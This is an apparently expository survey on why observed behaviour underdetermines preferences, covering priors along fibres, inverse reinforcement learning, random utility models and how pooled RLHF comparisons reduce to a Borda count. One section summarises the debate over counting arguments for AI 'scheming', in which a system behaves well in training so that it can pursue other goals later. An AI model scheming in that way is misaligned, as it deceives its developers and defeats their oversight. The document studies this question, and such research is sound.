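A hierarchical model describes a population by giving each person their own θ, drawn from an unknown population distribution. The researcher can collect more answers from each person, which reveals that person's y more precisely, or collect answers from more people, which reveals the distribution of y, but either way she learns only about y.

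*Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (Liao, 2024) states the split at the level of populations, where the prior is a belief about which distribution of hidden characteristics is true. Liao divides this prior into a belief about the observed distribution and a conditional belief about the hidden distribution given the observed one. Any two hidden distributions with the same pushforward give the data the same probability, so the likelihood cancels when we compare them, as it does for two points on a fibre.

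Liao's main example is estimating the effect of a treatment, such as going to college, when some outside factor encourages people to take it. The researcher may have a view about how many people do the opposite of what they are encouraged to do. But a single prior also commits her to beliefs about other things, such as how many people would take the treatment with or without encouragement, and Liao warns that this can make the results overconfident.

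In the running example, suppose θ1 and θ2 are independent normals across the population, with unknown means m1 and m2 and the same unknown variance. With data from enough people, the researcher learns that m1 − m2 = 1 and that each variance is ½. The data determine only the sum of the variances, so she can work out each one only because she assumed they were equal.

If her priors for m1 and m2 are independent normals with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, her posterior for m1 has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of about 7. This posterior gives a 44% chance that more than 99% of people have θ1 above zero, and a 38% chance that fewer than 1% do. If her priors have a standard deviation of 1 instead, these chances are 5% and 0.1%. Studying a million more people would not change any of these four probabilities.

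## Is there a neutral prior over the rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart?

Data never correct the prior along a fibre, so a researcher with no view about where on the fibre the reward lies may want a prior that favours no point on it. The researcher could spread the probability evenly, but there are several ways to do that along a curve.

Suppose Ben pays 10 cents for a ticket that may win him a small prize. Let θ1 be the value of the prize to him in dollars and θ2 his belief about the probability of winning it, both between 0 and 1. The researcher can observe neither. If Ben pays exactly what the ticket is worth to him, the researcher learns only the product, y = θ1θ2 = 0.1. The fibre is the curve of all pairs (θ1, θ2) with this product. At one end the prize is worth 10 cents to Ben and he is sure of winning it, and at the other it is worth a dollar and he gives himself one chance in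 ten. The researcher wants to know the chance that Ben values the prize at more than 50 cents.

| How the prior spreads probability | Chance that θ1 exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Evenly over the square of all pairs (θ1, θ2) | 0.30 |
| Evenly by length along the curve | 0.35 |
| Evenly in θ1 | 0.56 |
| Evenly in θ2 | 0.11 |

The last two rows take either θ1 or θ2 to be uniform on the curve, where each runs from 0.1 to 1. If θ1 is uniform, the chance that it exceeds 0.5 is 0.5/0.9. If θ2 is uniform, the chance is 0.1/0.9, because θ1 exceeds 0.5 when θ2 is below 0.2. For the second row, the curve is 1.46 long and 0.51 of that lies beyond θ1 = 0.5, so the chance is 0.51/1.46. For the first row, given θ1, y is uniform between 0 and θ1, so θ1 and y have joint density 1/θ1. At y = 0.1 the density of θ1 is therefore proportional to 1/θ1, and the chance is log 2/log 10. All four answers fit the ticket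 price equally well.

### From an even square to an uneven curve

The first two rows differ because conditioning on y = 0.1 uses a thin band of points whose width varies along the curve. The band contains the points whose product lies between 0.1 and 0.1 + δ, and we find how probability is distributed in it as δ shrinks to zero. At right angles to the curve, the product changes at the rate |∇Q| = √(θ1² + θ2²), so the band is about δ/|∇Q| wide. This rate is about 1 at the ends of the curve and 0.45 in the middle, so the band is more than twice as wide in the middle, and an even spread over the square puts more probability per unit of length there. In general, a prior with density p⁰ has a conditional density along the fibre proportional to p⁰/|∇Q|. In the original running example, |∇Q| is √2 everywhere, so this difference doesn't arise.

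Other bands shrink to the same curve. The band of all points within a distance δ of the curve has constant width and gives 0.35. The band of all points where θ2 is within δ of 0.1/θ1 has constant height and gives 0.56. So a single uniform distribution on the square gives three different answers for the same curve. This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which textbooks usually explain with a random point on a globe. If we learn that the point's latitude is zero, it is equally likely to be anywhere on the equator. If we learn its longitude instead, it is more likely to be near the equator than near a pole, even though the equator and the meridians are parts of circles of the same size.

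The paradox arises because the curve has probability zero, so conditioning on it makes sense only once we say which quantity we measured. In Ben's case the researcher measured the product, so the update is unambiguous, and a uniform prior on the square gives 0.30. But assuming a uniform distribution over the square is different from assuming one along the curve, and a researcher who treats the two as the same will get wrong answers.

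This difference explains the errors in Uy and Grigoriu's earlier example, where the true distribution was uniform over the square but the reconstruction was uniform by length along each curve. The quarter near the origin lost the most probability because the curves bend sharply there and |∇Q| is small. On Ben's curve, the stretch with both parameters below ½ has 40% of the true probability but only 30% of the length.

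Publicly available software for this method measures evenness by area instead. It recovers the uniform distribution in this experiment, but only because it assumes that distribution from the start. Uy and Grigoriu show that it fails when θ1 and θ2 have other beta distributions. They still think an even spread can serve as a first model, which the researcher can adjust as more information comes in.

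### Even in which coordinates?

The uniform prior on the square depends on our choice to describe Ben by θ1 and θ2. If we instead make the pair (θ1², θ2) uniform, the prior density in the old coordinates is proportional to θ1. This cancels the factor 1/θ1 in the conditional density, and the answer becomes 0.56. If we make (θ1, θ2²) uniform, the answer becomes 0.11. Not knowing a quantity gives us no reason to put a uniform prior on it rather than on its square or its logarithm.

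A uniform prior also needs limits, and the choice of limits affects the result. Anna's fibre in the running example, θ1 − θ2 = 1, is an infinitely long line. If the researcher limits θ1 and θ2 to the range from −M to M, Anna's θ1 lies between 1 − M and M, and the chance that it is positive is M/(2M − 1). This chance is 100% for M = 1, 67% for M = 2 and 53% for M = 10. Centring the range on zero is a further assumption. With a range from 0 to 2M, the chance would be 100% for every M above ½.

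The standard statistical answer to the problem of coordinates doesn't work here. In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how well the data distinguish neighbouring parameter values. His rule gives the same distribution whichever coordinates are used. But the data can't distinguish neighbouring points on a fibre, so the determinant is zero everywhere and the rule produces no prior. The researcher could apply it to y alone, but that wouldn't determine how to spread probability along each fibre.

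### Making every policy equally likely

We could also judge a prior by the behaviour it predicts, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They want to use an expert's policy in one environment to choose a policy for another. Picking any reward that fits the expert may fail badly, and guarding against the worst such reward may be too cautious, so they average over all the rewards that fit, which requires a prior. Ramachandran and Amir had suggested a uniform prior over all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli ask whether this prior makes every deterministic policy equally likely before any data arrive.

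Drawing every reward independently from the same distribution does not make every policy equally likely to be optimal. In one counterexample, an agent in state 1 can stay there or move to state 2, which it can never leave and which offers two actions. As the discount factor approaches 1, staying in state 1 is best only if it has a higher reward than both actions in state 2. This happens a third of the time, because state 2 has two chances of a high reward and state 1 has only one. Each of the two policies that stay in state 1 therefore has a 1/6 probability of being optimal, and each of the two that leave has a 1/3 probability.

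The bias can be more extreme if rewards depend only on the state, as they did in Ramachandran and Amir's work. In the two-state example, where the agent can stay or switch, an optimal agent would then switch in both states only if their rewards were exactly equal, so a uniform prior gives that policy zero probability.

Lazzati and Metelli's alternative puts limits on the value function instead of on the rewards. For an optimal agent, their prior makes each V(s) uniform over an interval centred on zero, and makes the penalty for each action the agent avoids uniform between zero and a fixed maximum. They choose the interval's width for each policy so that every deterministic policy gets the same total probability. They construct similar priors for the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models.

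They then look for the policy with the smallest average loss over the fibre. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so this is the best policy for the fibre's average reward, which they call the centroid. The centroids have simple formulas, up to a harmless rescaling.

| Behaviour model | Average reward on the fibre |
|---|---|
| Optimal | In the states that the expert visits, 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others |
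| Soft-optimal | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a\|s), minus the logarithm of the highest action probability in state s |

A researcher can estimate all three from recorded behaviour alone. The second is the pseudo-reward from earlier, because the prior spreads V evenly around zero. In the two-state example, this reward predicts that the agent will be indifferent when the switch breaks. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier work found this reward to be error-prone in new environments, but they defend it as the choice that minimises average error when the researcher has no further information.

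Their simulations used a 10 by 10 grid. In one, the expert moved right for a few cells and then stopped. The new environment reversed the arrow actions, so "right" moved the agent left. The chosen policy tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. It closely resembled a policy designed to match how often the expert took each action in each cell, except that it treated all visited cells as equally important. Repeating the actions makes sense if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but less so if the expert only wanted to get somewhere. The simulations compare the policy with the expert's behaviour, not with a true reward, so they can't show which the expert wanted.

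### Equal policies and unequal fibres

Even if we accept that all policies should be equally likely, we still have to choose the conditional distribution on each fibre. That assumption restricts only the predicted distribution of behaviour, which the observed distribution will replace anyway.

The two-state example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose one prior of Lazzati and Metelli's kind lets V(1) and V(2) each range from −5 to 5, and another lets V(1) range from 0 to 10 and V(2) from −10 to 0. Both are unbiased by Lazzati and Metelli's standard, because each gives the fibre of every policy the same area. But under the second prior V averages (5, −5), so the average reward predicts that the agent will press the broken switch 99.99% of the time, compared with half the time under the first prior.

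For a soft-optimal agent, it isn't clear what "equally likely" means, because there are infinitely many policies and the answer depends on the coordinates used to describe them, as it did for rewards. Take one state, two actions and λ = 1, and let p be the probability of the first action. If all fibres have the same length, the factor 1/|∇Q| makes the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), uniform, but not p. If each action's log-probability is at least −5, this prior gives an 8% chance that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas a uniform distribution of p would give about 20%.

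A prior that is even in one environment may also be uneven in another. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with an agent in state 1 that has two actions, both of which keep it there. Their prior makes each action equally likely to be the better one. If the second action instead leads to state 2, which the agent can never leave, then under the same prior a patient agent moves there with probability 2/3, given a maximum penalty of 2 and the other limits in their proof. They reject the original uniform prior for a known environment, but they also prove that it meets their own criterion, treating all deterministic policies equally on average, when the environment is unknown and its transition probabilities are uniformly random.

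The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to possibilities that we have no reason to distinguish. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to the variables that explain the others. Rewards explain policies, so on this view the prior should be uniform over rewards rather than over policies, even if the resulting distribution of policies is uneven. Belrose and Pope (2024) discuss the proposal in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, but reject both it and the principle itself. Even if Huemer is right, his rule doesn't tell us whether the prior should be uniform over θ1 or over θ1².

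### Maximum entropy needs a base measure

Edwin Jaynes argued in 1957 that, among the distributions that fit what we know, we should choose the one with the highest entropy. In the example with four types of people, this rule divides the middle group equally between those who value both goods and those who value neither, so 55% of people have θ1 = 1. But suppose the researcher splits the type that values neither good into people who have tried the goods and people who have not. The middle group now contains three types, each type gets a third of it, and the share with θ1 = 1 falls to 47%, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

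For continuous parameters, the usual formula, −∫ p log p, gives different results in different coordinates. The standard remedy is to choose a base measure m and maximise

−∫ p(θ) log(p(θ)/m(θ)) dθ.

If m is a probability density, this is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from m. Maximising it therefore gives the consistent distribution closest to m, which is the data-consistent update with m as the prior. For Ben, a base measure that is even over the square gives 0.30, and one that is even over θ1² and θ2 gives 0.56. So maximum entropy can't provide a neutral prior unless we already have a neutral base measure.

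In the running example, entropy has no maximum under a flat base measure, because spreading people further along the lines always raises it. The researcher can get a maximum by also fixing the average of (θ1 + θ2)² at some number s². Then θ1 + θ2 is normal with mean 0 and variance s², independent of y, and the share of people with θ1 above zero is Φ(1/√(1 + s²)). This is 76% for s = 1 and 54% for s = 10. The maximum entropy principle makes the distribution of θ1 + θ2 normal, but the share depends on s, which can't be inferred from the choices. Uy and Grigoriu include maximum entropy among the tools for combining data on the outputs with additional information such as the moments of θ. This use is sensible because the additional information, rather than the principle, then supplies what is known about the fibres.

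Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning doesn't provide a neutral prior over these rewards, because it maximises the entropy of the agent's actions rather than that of the distribution over rewards. This leads to the soft-optimal model, in which the rewards that fit a given behaviour still have one free number per state.

### Simplicity and irrational agents

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits, and a researcher might do the same with rewards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider someone who knows an agent's policy π perfectly but knows neither its reward function nor its planner, their term for the behaviour model that turns rewards into actions. A planner and a reward together explain the behaviour if applying the planner to the reward produces π. They measure the simplicity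 of each pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Three absurd pairs always fit:

- The planner produces π whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.

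The agent wants nothing under the first, always does exactly what it wants under the second, and always does what it wants least under the third.

These pairs are also about as simple as any pair that fits can be. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits gives π, so a program for such a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. We can build each of the three pairs by adding a few instructions to a program for π. A realistic account of a person also has to specify which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes extra information, which makes the realistic account more complex than the absurd ones.

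They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward in any pair leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the pair's length. Anna's choices would fit just as well if she preferred good 2, disliked money and always took whichever option was worse for her. Watching her in more environments wouldn't distinguish the two pairs, because they predict the same behaviour in all of them.

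The argument isn't fully formal, because complexity depends on the programming language. In a language that encodes the realistic pair as the single symbol 0, that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, but defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. A simplicity prior depends on the choice of language in the same way that a uniform prior depends on the choice of coordinates.

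A simplicity prior is more useful if the researcher already knows the behaviour model, since that excludes the reversed pair, but it still can't reliably separate rewards on the same fibre. For a chess player, "win the game" and log π are two such rewards. We can describe log π briefly, as the log-probabilities of a soft-optimal player who wants to win, instead of listing its values for every position. That description differs from "win the game" by only a few words, and the choice of language again determines which is shorter.

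### Counting the goals of an AI system

A dispute about whether future AI systems will deceive their developers also depends on the choice of measure. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* considers systems that behave well in training only so that they can pursue other goals later. A very wide range of goals could motivate this, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do equally well in training. So there are "more" schemers among the systems that fit, and other things equal we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, on which the many ways of becoming a schemer only make the possibility worth taking seriously, and he admits that it is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers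 from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the others wrong, but trained networks do generalise. Commenters on their essay answered that counting always needs a measure, and that simpler functions should get more weight. With such weights, they argued, counting predicts that networks will generalise and still predicts that most of the goals that fit are bad ones. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) similarly defines counting arguments so that they apply only if we have no strong reason to expect the rarer kind. The addition example refutes a uniform measure over functions, but it doesn't settle which measure to use over goals that produce the same behaviour in training.

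### Priors with evidence behind them

A prior can be reasonable without being neutral, because it can rest on evidence from outside the data. Skalse and Abate prove that a rule for picking one reward from each fibre gives the right result for every possible true reward only if the ambiguity was already harmless. If two rewards on a fibre lead to different results, the rule gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them. But a researcher seldom needs a rule that works for every possible reward. Skalse and Abate note that some of the ambiguity can disappear if the true reward is known to belong to a limited set. For example, if we know that an agent gets a reward for only one transition, potential shaping no longer creates any ambiguity, since no two rewards of that kind differ by a potential. If true rewards come from a known distribution, a rule may be right with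 high probability.

Other populations are one source of such knowledge. Suppose that in a neighbouring town a study did offer each good against nothing, and found that θ1 and θ2 were independent normals with means 2 and 1 and variances of 1. If the researcher in the running example uses this as her prior, the update gives a share of 99% with θ1 above zero. This figure depends on the assumption that people in the two towns who make the same choices between the goods have the same distribution of values. She can't test that assumption with her own data, because if everyone in her town valued both goods 2 units less, she would see the same choices, but the true share would be 50%.

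Biology can also help set the prior. In the room temperature example, the researcher knew how uncomfortable people were at 20 °C but not whether they were too hot or too cold. People who sit still in light clothes tend to find 20 °C cool, so for office workers she has good reason to put more than half of the probability on wanting a warmer room, though this doesn't give her an exact figure.

An evolutionary theory of how people plan might also supply a prior over planners. Some apparent biases may have been efficient ways for a mind with limited time to pursue its goals in our ancestors' environments. Armstrong and Mindermann think that deriving a prior this way would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly not the case.

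A researcher may know how an artificial agent was trained. Suppose she knows that the programmer of the agent in the two-state example never gave a reward below −1 or above 1. If the agent's own rewards also lie in this range, the uniform policy implies that V(1) − V(2) is between about −1.05 and 1.05. When the switch breaks, the agent will press it with a probability between 28% and 72%, whereas without this knowledge any probability strictly between 0 and 1 was possible. But this holds only if the agent came to value what the programmer rewarded, and an agent with quite different rewards could have behaved identically throughout training.

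## Can a population's choices reveal its mix of preferences?

So far, the researcher has known how each person behaves, and the difficulty was that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Sales records and opinion polls often show only what share of people chose each option from each menu, not how the people who chose a given option on Monday chose on Tuesday. Without that link, the researcher may be unable to infer the mix of preferences, even if each person's full behaviour would reveal that person's preferences exactly.

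H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak set out the standard model, called random utility, in 1960. Each person ranks a finite set of options without ties and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. A ranking therefore corresponds to θ, and a population is a distribution over rankings. For each possible menu separately, the researcher sees only the share of people who choose each option, much like the separately measured outputs that Jiang and colleagues tried to fit. If she could instead watch one person choose from every pair of options, she could write down that person's ranking, so every fibre would be a single point.

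### Fishburn's two populations

Peter Fishburn gave an example with four options in 1998, and *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) builds a general theory on it. Here abcd means the ranking that puts a first, then b, then c, then d. In population 1, half the people have the ranking abcd and half have badc. In population 2, half have abdc and half have bacd. Both populations produce the same choice shares on all 11 menus with at least two options.

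| Menus | Shares in both populations |
|---|---|
| {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c, d} | a 50%, b 50% |
| {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, c, d} | a 100% |
| {b, c}, {b, d}, {b, c, d} | b 100% |
| {c, d} | c 50%, d 50% |

Everyone in both populations ranks a and b above c and d. If a menu contains both a and b, each person chooses whichever of the two they prefer, and half of each population prefers a. If it contains just one of them, everyone takes it. The order of c and d matters only when the menu contains nothing else, and half of each population prefers c.

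But the two populations link these tastes in opposite ways. In population 1, people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, while in population 2 they prefer d to c. Suppose a and b are main courses, c and d are desserts, and a caterer offers two set meals, a with c and b with d. Everyone in population 1 can have both the main course and the dessert they prefer, while each person in population 2 can have only one of the two.

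Any mixture of the two populations also fits the data, so the share of people who prefer both a to b and c to d could be anything from 0 to 50%.

Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent observations suggests why choices can fail to identify the population's mix of preferences once there are four options. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, and the shares of the population holding each ranking must sum to 1, so 23 shares are unknown. Choices from the 11 menus give only 17 independent numbers. With three options both counts are 5, and Block and Marschak showed that the choices then always determine a unique mix. With ten options, there are 3,628,799 unknown shares and only 4,097 independent numbers.

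### When only one population fits

With three options, we can find the share of each ranking by subtraction. Suppose 70% of people choose b from {b, c} and 45% choose b from {a, b, c}. The difference, 25%, is the share of people who prefer b to c but like a best, so they rank the options abc.

With four options, similar sums give the share of people who put certain options at the top, in any order, and a certain option next. For example, we can find the share who rank both a and b above c, and c above d. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that some distribution over rankings fits the data exactly when none of these calculated shares is negative. Every distribution that fits agrees on them, and the data determine nothing else. (Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, proves a similar condition for surveys in which people name both the best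 and the worst option on a menu, which would tell Fishburn's populations apart.)

Turansick treats the calculated shares as traffic on a road network. Each person starts at the full set of options and removes their favourite, then their next favourite, and so on. Someone with the ranking abcd travels from {a, b, c, d} to {b, c, d}, then to {c, d}, then to {d}, and finally to the empty set. The data give the amount of traffic on each road but not the routes people take. In Fishburn's example, half the people reach {c, d} by removing a and then b, and the other half by removing b and then a. Half of all the people then remove c, and half remove d. The data don't show how many of those who removed a first went on to remove c rather than d.

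Turansick proves that uniqueness fails only in this way, so the population is unique exactly when no two routes along roads with traffic arrive at the same set by different roads and later separate again. A researcher who has found one population that fits can check whether it is unique by looking for two rankings, both with positive shares, that have the same options at the top in a different order and also order the remaining options differently. If she finds such a pair, she can swap the lower parts of the two rankings for some of the people, and the new population will fit equally well. A finite series of such swaps leads from any population that fits to any other.

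The result affects the models that economists use most. In a logit model, each option has a fixed value plus a personal shock, as in Rust's model. The shocks give every ranking a positive probability, so with four or more options, some other population always fits the choices equally well. A researcher who assumes logit will get a single answer, but only because of the assumed shocks. Turansick also shows that whenever the choices don't identify the share of each ranking, they don't identify which rankings occur in the population either.

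Several economists have looked for restrictions that restore uniqueness. Elchin Suleymanov's 2024 restriction requires that, once we know which options are in the top group and which are in the rest, the order within one group is independent of the order within the other. In Fishburn's example, this assigns 25% of the population to each of the four possible rankings. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) points out that the restriction loses no explanatory power, because every set of shares that some population could produce has exactly one explanation of this kind. For the same reason, no such data could be evidence against the restriction. Like fixing the reward of one action in Rust's model, it picks one of the answers that fit without giving evidence for that answer.

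Another approach starts with an order of the options from outside the data, such as cheapest to most expensive. It requires single crossing, which means that people can be lined up so that, for any two options, those who prefer the earlier one all stand on the same side. Turansick applies this approach to Fishburn's data. If the outside order is a, b, c, d, only population 1 has this property. If it is a, b, d, c, only population 2 does. The researcher's conclusion about how tastes go together therefore depends on the order she starts from.

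We could also exclude some rankings before looking at the data. But Turansick (2025), in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, finds that if choices are to identify the mix of preferences, the fraction of rankings a model can allow falls rapidly towards zero as the number of options grows. With many options, we would have to exclude nearly every ranking.

### Choices between lotteries

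A population's mix of preferences is easier to identify uniquely when the options are lotteries and everyone maximises expected utility, valuing each lottery by the average utility of its prizes. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that, in this case, the shares of people choosing each lottery from every menu determine the distribution of preferences.

The simplest case has prizes of $0, $50 and $100. We can set the utilities of $0 and $100 to 0 and 1, because this only fixes the units. Each person then has a single unknown number u, the utility of $50. A person offered a choice between $50 for certain and a chance t of $100 takes the gamble if u is below t. By varying t, a researcher learns the whole distribution of u.

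With four prizes, each person has two unknown utilities, u1 and u2, and the researcher needs their joint distribution. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a short proof that the researcher can find it. The researcher lets people choose between a lottery in which every prize has some chance and a slightly altered version. If the alteration changes the chances of the two middle prizes and the best prize in proportion to r1, r2 and −t, a person keeps the original lottery when r1u1 + r2u2 is below t. By trying every such change, the researcher learns the distribution of every weighted sum of u1 and u2. These distributions determine the joint distribution by the Cramér–Wold theorem. In the running example, the researcher saw the distribution of only one weighted sum, θ1 − θ2.

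The proof assumes expected utility, but experiments show that people depart from it systematically. Lin therefore asks how far the assumption can be relaxed. Choices still determine a unique mix of preferences if people are also averse to disappointment, which adds one number to each person's preferences. They need not do so for a broader class called betweenness preferences, which require only that a mixture of two lotteries is ranked between them. Lin's counterexample with three prizes resembles Fishburn's. Two types of people agree on which lotteries are as good as the middle prize, and swapping their preferences among the worse lotteries leaves every choice share unchanged.

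In weighted expected utility, where each prize has a weight as well as a utility, the answer depends on the number of prizes. If everyone prefers a better chance of more money, the population's choices reveal a unique mix of preferences with three prizes but not with four or more. Jay Lu has proved uniqueness for a model in which each person's preferences involve infinitely many parameters, so the number of parameters isn't the deciding factor. Lin leaves open what is.

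A good fit doesn't show that the assumption is true, either. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, constructs a population in which nobody maximises expected utility but whose choices as a group fit it perfectly. With three prizes, each lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle. In both this population and a suitable population of expected-utility maximisers, people disagree about which prize is best, and the share who choose lottery p from any three lotteries is ½(1 − α/180), where α is the angle in degrees at p in the triangle that the three lotteries form. If the angles are equal, each lottery gets a third of the choices. By Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem, exactly one distribution of expected-utility preferences fits these data, but nobody in Lin's population has any of those preferences.

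### Anonymous comparisons in AI training

Companies that train language models on human feedback usually have even less information than the share of people choosing each option from every menu, because they pool comparisons between two answers without regard to who made them. These comparisons alone may not reveal how many people like an answer best. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) considers data in which every comparison comes out 50–50. With three answers, a, b and c, this happens if all six rankings are equally common, so that a third of people put a first. It also happens if half the people put a first and half put it last, with each half evenly split on the order of b and c. A third possibility is that half rank them b, a, c and half rank them c, a, b, so that nobody puts a first.

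The strength of people's preferences is harder still to recover. The usual behaviour model, Bradley–Terry, is the earlier formula for noisy comparisons with β = 1. A person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's reward minus B's for that person. The table shows two populations that would each give A 60% of the pooled votes.

| Population | Group | Chance of choosing A | Reward difference d | Average d |
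|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | Everyone | 0.600 | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| Two groups | Three quarters | 0.799 | +1.38 | −0.42 |
| | One quarter | 0.003 | −5.81 | |

In the second population, A gets 0.75 × 0.799 + 0.25 × 0.003 = 60% of the votes, but B has the higher average reward because most people mildly prefer A while a minority strongly prefers B. The minority already chooses B almost every time, so a stronger preference would hardly change the vote. If the minority's reward difference (A minus B) were −20 and the majority chose A with probability 0.8, A would still get 60% of the votes, and the average difference would be about −4. If instead a quarter of people preferred A by 20 units and the rest chose it with probability 0.467, A would again get 60%, but the average difference would be about +4.9.

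These averages also assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy, because choices reveal rewards only relative to noise, as they do for a single agent. A researcher would need this assumption to average voters' rewards even if they knew which group each voter belonged to.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average rewards from anonymous comparisons. In their example, choices have no noise and answer a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, answer b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of 1. In another, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so an algorithm that sees only the votes must give the same output for both and will be wrong about at least one.

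Mistakes can help to measure one person's rewards, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that they don't solve this problem. Their result holds for any continuous behaviour model, including the logistic one, when there are at least two answers and two types of people. Methods that minimise an average loss can't recover the variance of the reward difference across people either. In the example above, this variance is 0 if everyone is alike and about 9.7 with two groups. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adds that, for any algorithm, the gap between its output and a population's average rewards can be arbitrarily large.

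Shirali and colleagues give a reason for maximising the average reward across types. They argue that adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes no choices, so it shouldn't change which answer counts as best for the population. Averages and other weighted sums meet this requirement, but maximising the reward of the worst-off type doesn't, because adding 10 to one type's rewards can change which type is worst off. They regard the choice of weights as a question of social policy, and accept that a policymaker may want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

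### Why standard training follows the Borda count

Training produces a reward function whether or not the votes determine the average reward. The usual method gives each answer a single reward and chooses the rewards that make the observed votes most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, if people compare all pairs equally often, these rewards rank the answers by their average share of the vote against the alternatives, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count.

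To see why, write σ(d) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), r(a) for the reward of answer a, and p(a, c) for the share of people who prefer a to c. At the best fit, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over all the other answers c. The model's predicted average vote for each answer therefore equals its actual average vote. Now suppose that a has a higher average vote than b but that r(a) is no higher than r(b). The model would then predict that a does no better than b against every other answer and gets at most half the votes against b. Its predicted average for a would be no higher than for b, which contradicts the equation.

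The Borda count can disagree with both the average reward and the majority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer a at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Those same 60% and another 30% value answer b at 3, and the remaining 10% value it at 1. Everyone values answer c at 2.

| Answer | Average reward | Votes against a | Votes against b | Votes against c | Average vote |
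|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| c | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

Answer *a* has by far the highest average reward, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But *b* gets so many votes against *c* that its average vote is higher than that of *a*. If we set the reward of *c* to 0, the best fit assigns a reward of about 1.03 to *a* and about 1.17 to *b*. A language model trained to maximise this reward would choose *b*.

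The people who like a best could prevent this by lying. If they all said they preferred c to b, b's share of the vote against c would fall from 90% to 30%, and a would rank first. The Borda count is well known for giving voters an incentive to lie in this way, and standard training gives annotators the same incentive.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count in terms of each person's own rewards. It replaces each person's reward for an answer with the answer's percentile among all the answers for that person, then averages the percentiles across people. Once an answer is someone's favourite, a stronger preference for it doesn't raise its score. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions and is trained on votes from mostly well-off users. Information about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families, slightly annoys the majority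 but matters a great deal to the minority. Standard training would teach the chatbot to leave it out. But they also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

In some populations, the average reward and the Borda count rank answers the same way. If each person's deviations from the average reward are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, standard training ranks the answers in order of average reward. These conditions are plausible if the disagreement is mostly random error, but much less so if some topics divide people more than others.

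The result also depends on which answers people compare, even with unlimited data. In the table, if nobody had compared anything with c, training would have ranked a above b. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the people have rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for three answers, and the other half have rewards of 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. If the first two answers are equally common among the alternatives, training ranks the second above the first when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but ranks the first above the second when it makes up 4%. Shirali and colleagues also prove that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the votes without a separate reward model, follows the same rule.

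The theorem assumes that the reward function can assign any value to any answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that reward functions that are linear in a fixed set of features can't reproduce the Borda count in general. Real reward models are neural networks, which are far more flexible but still share parameters across answers, so they should follow the rule only approximately. Developers could also choose a different rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work showing that suitably reweighting the training loss makes the ranking respect majorities. However, majorities, like Borda counts, depend only on the vote shares. Average rewards also depend on information that the shares leave out, and reweighting can't supply it.

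### Experiments with pooled preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. Their options were the numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone, and an option x above 0.8 was worth either 2x or nothing, with equal probability. Each option's average reward therefore equals its own number, so option 1 is the best. But the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count, which ranks option 1 equal to option 0.45.

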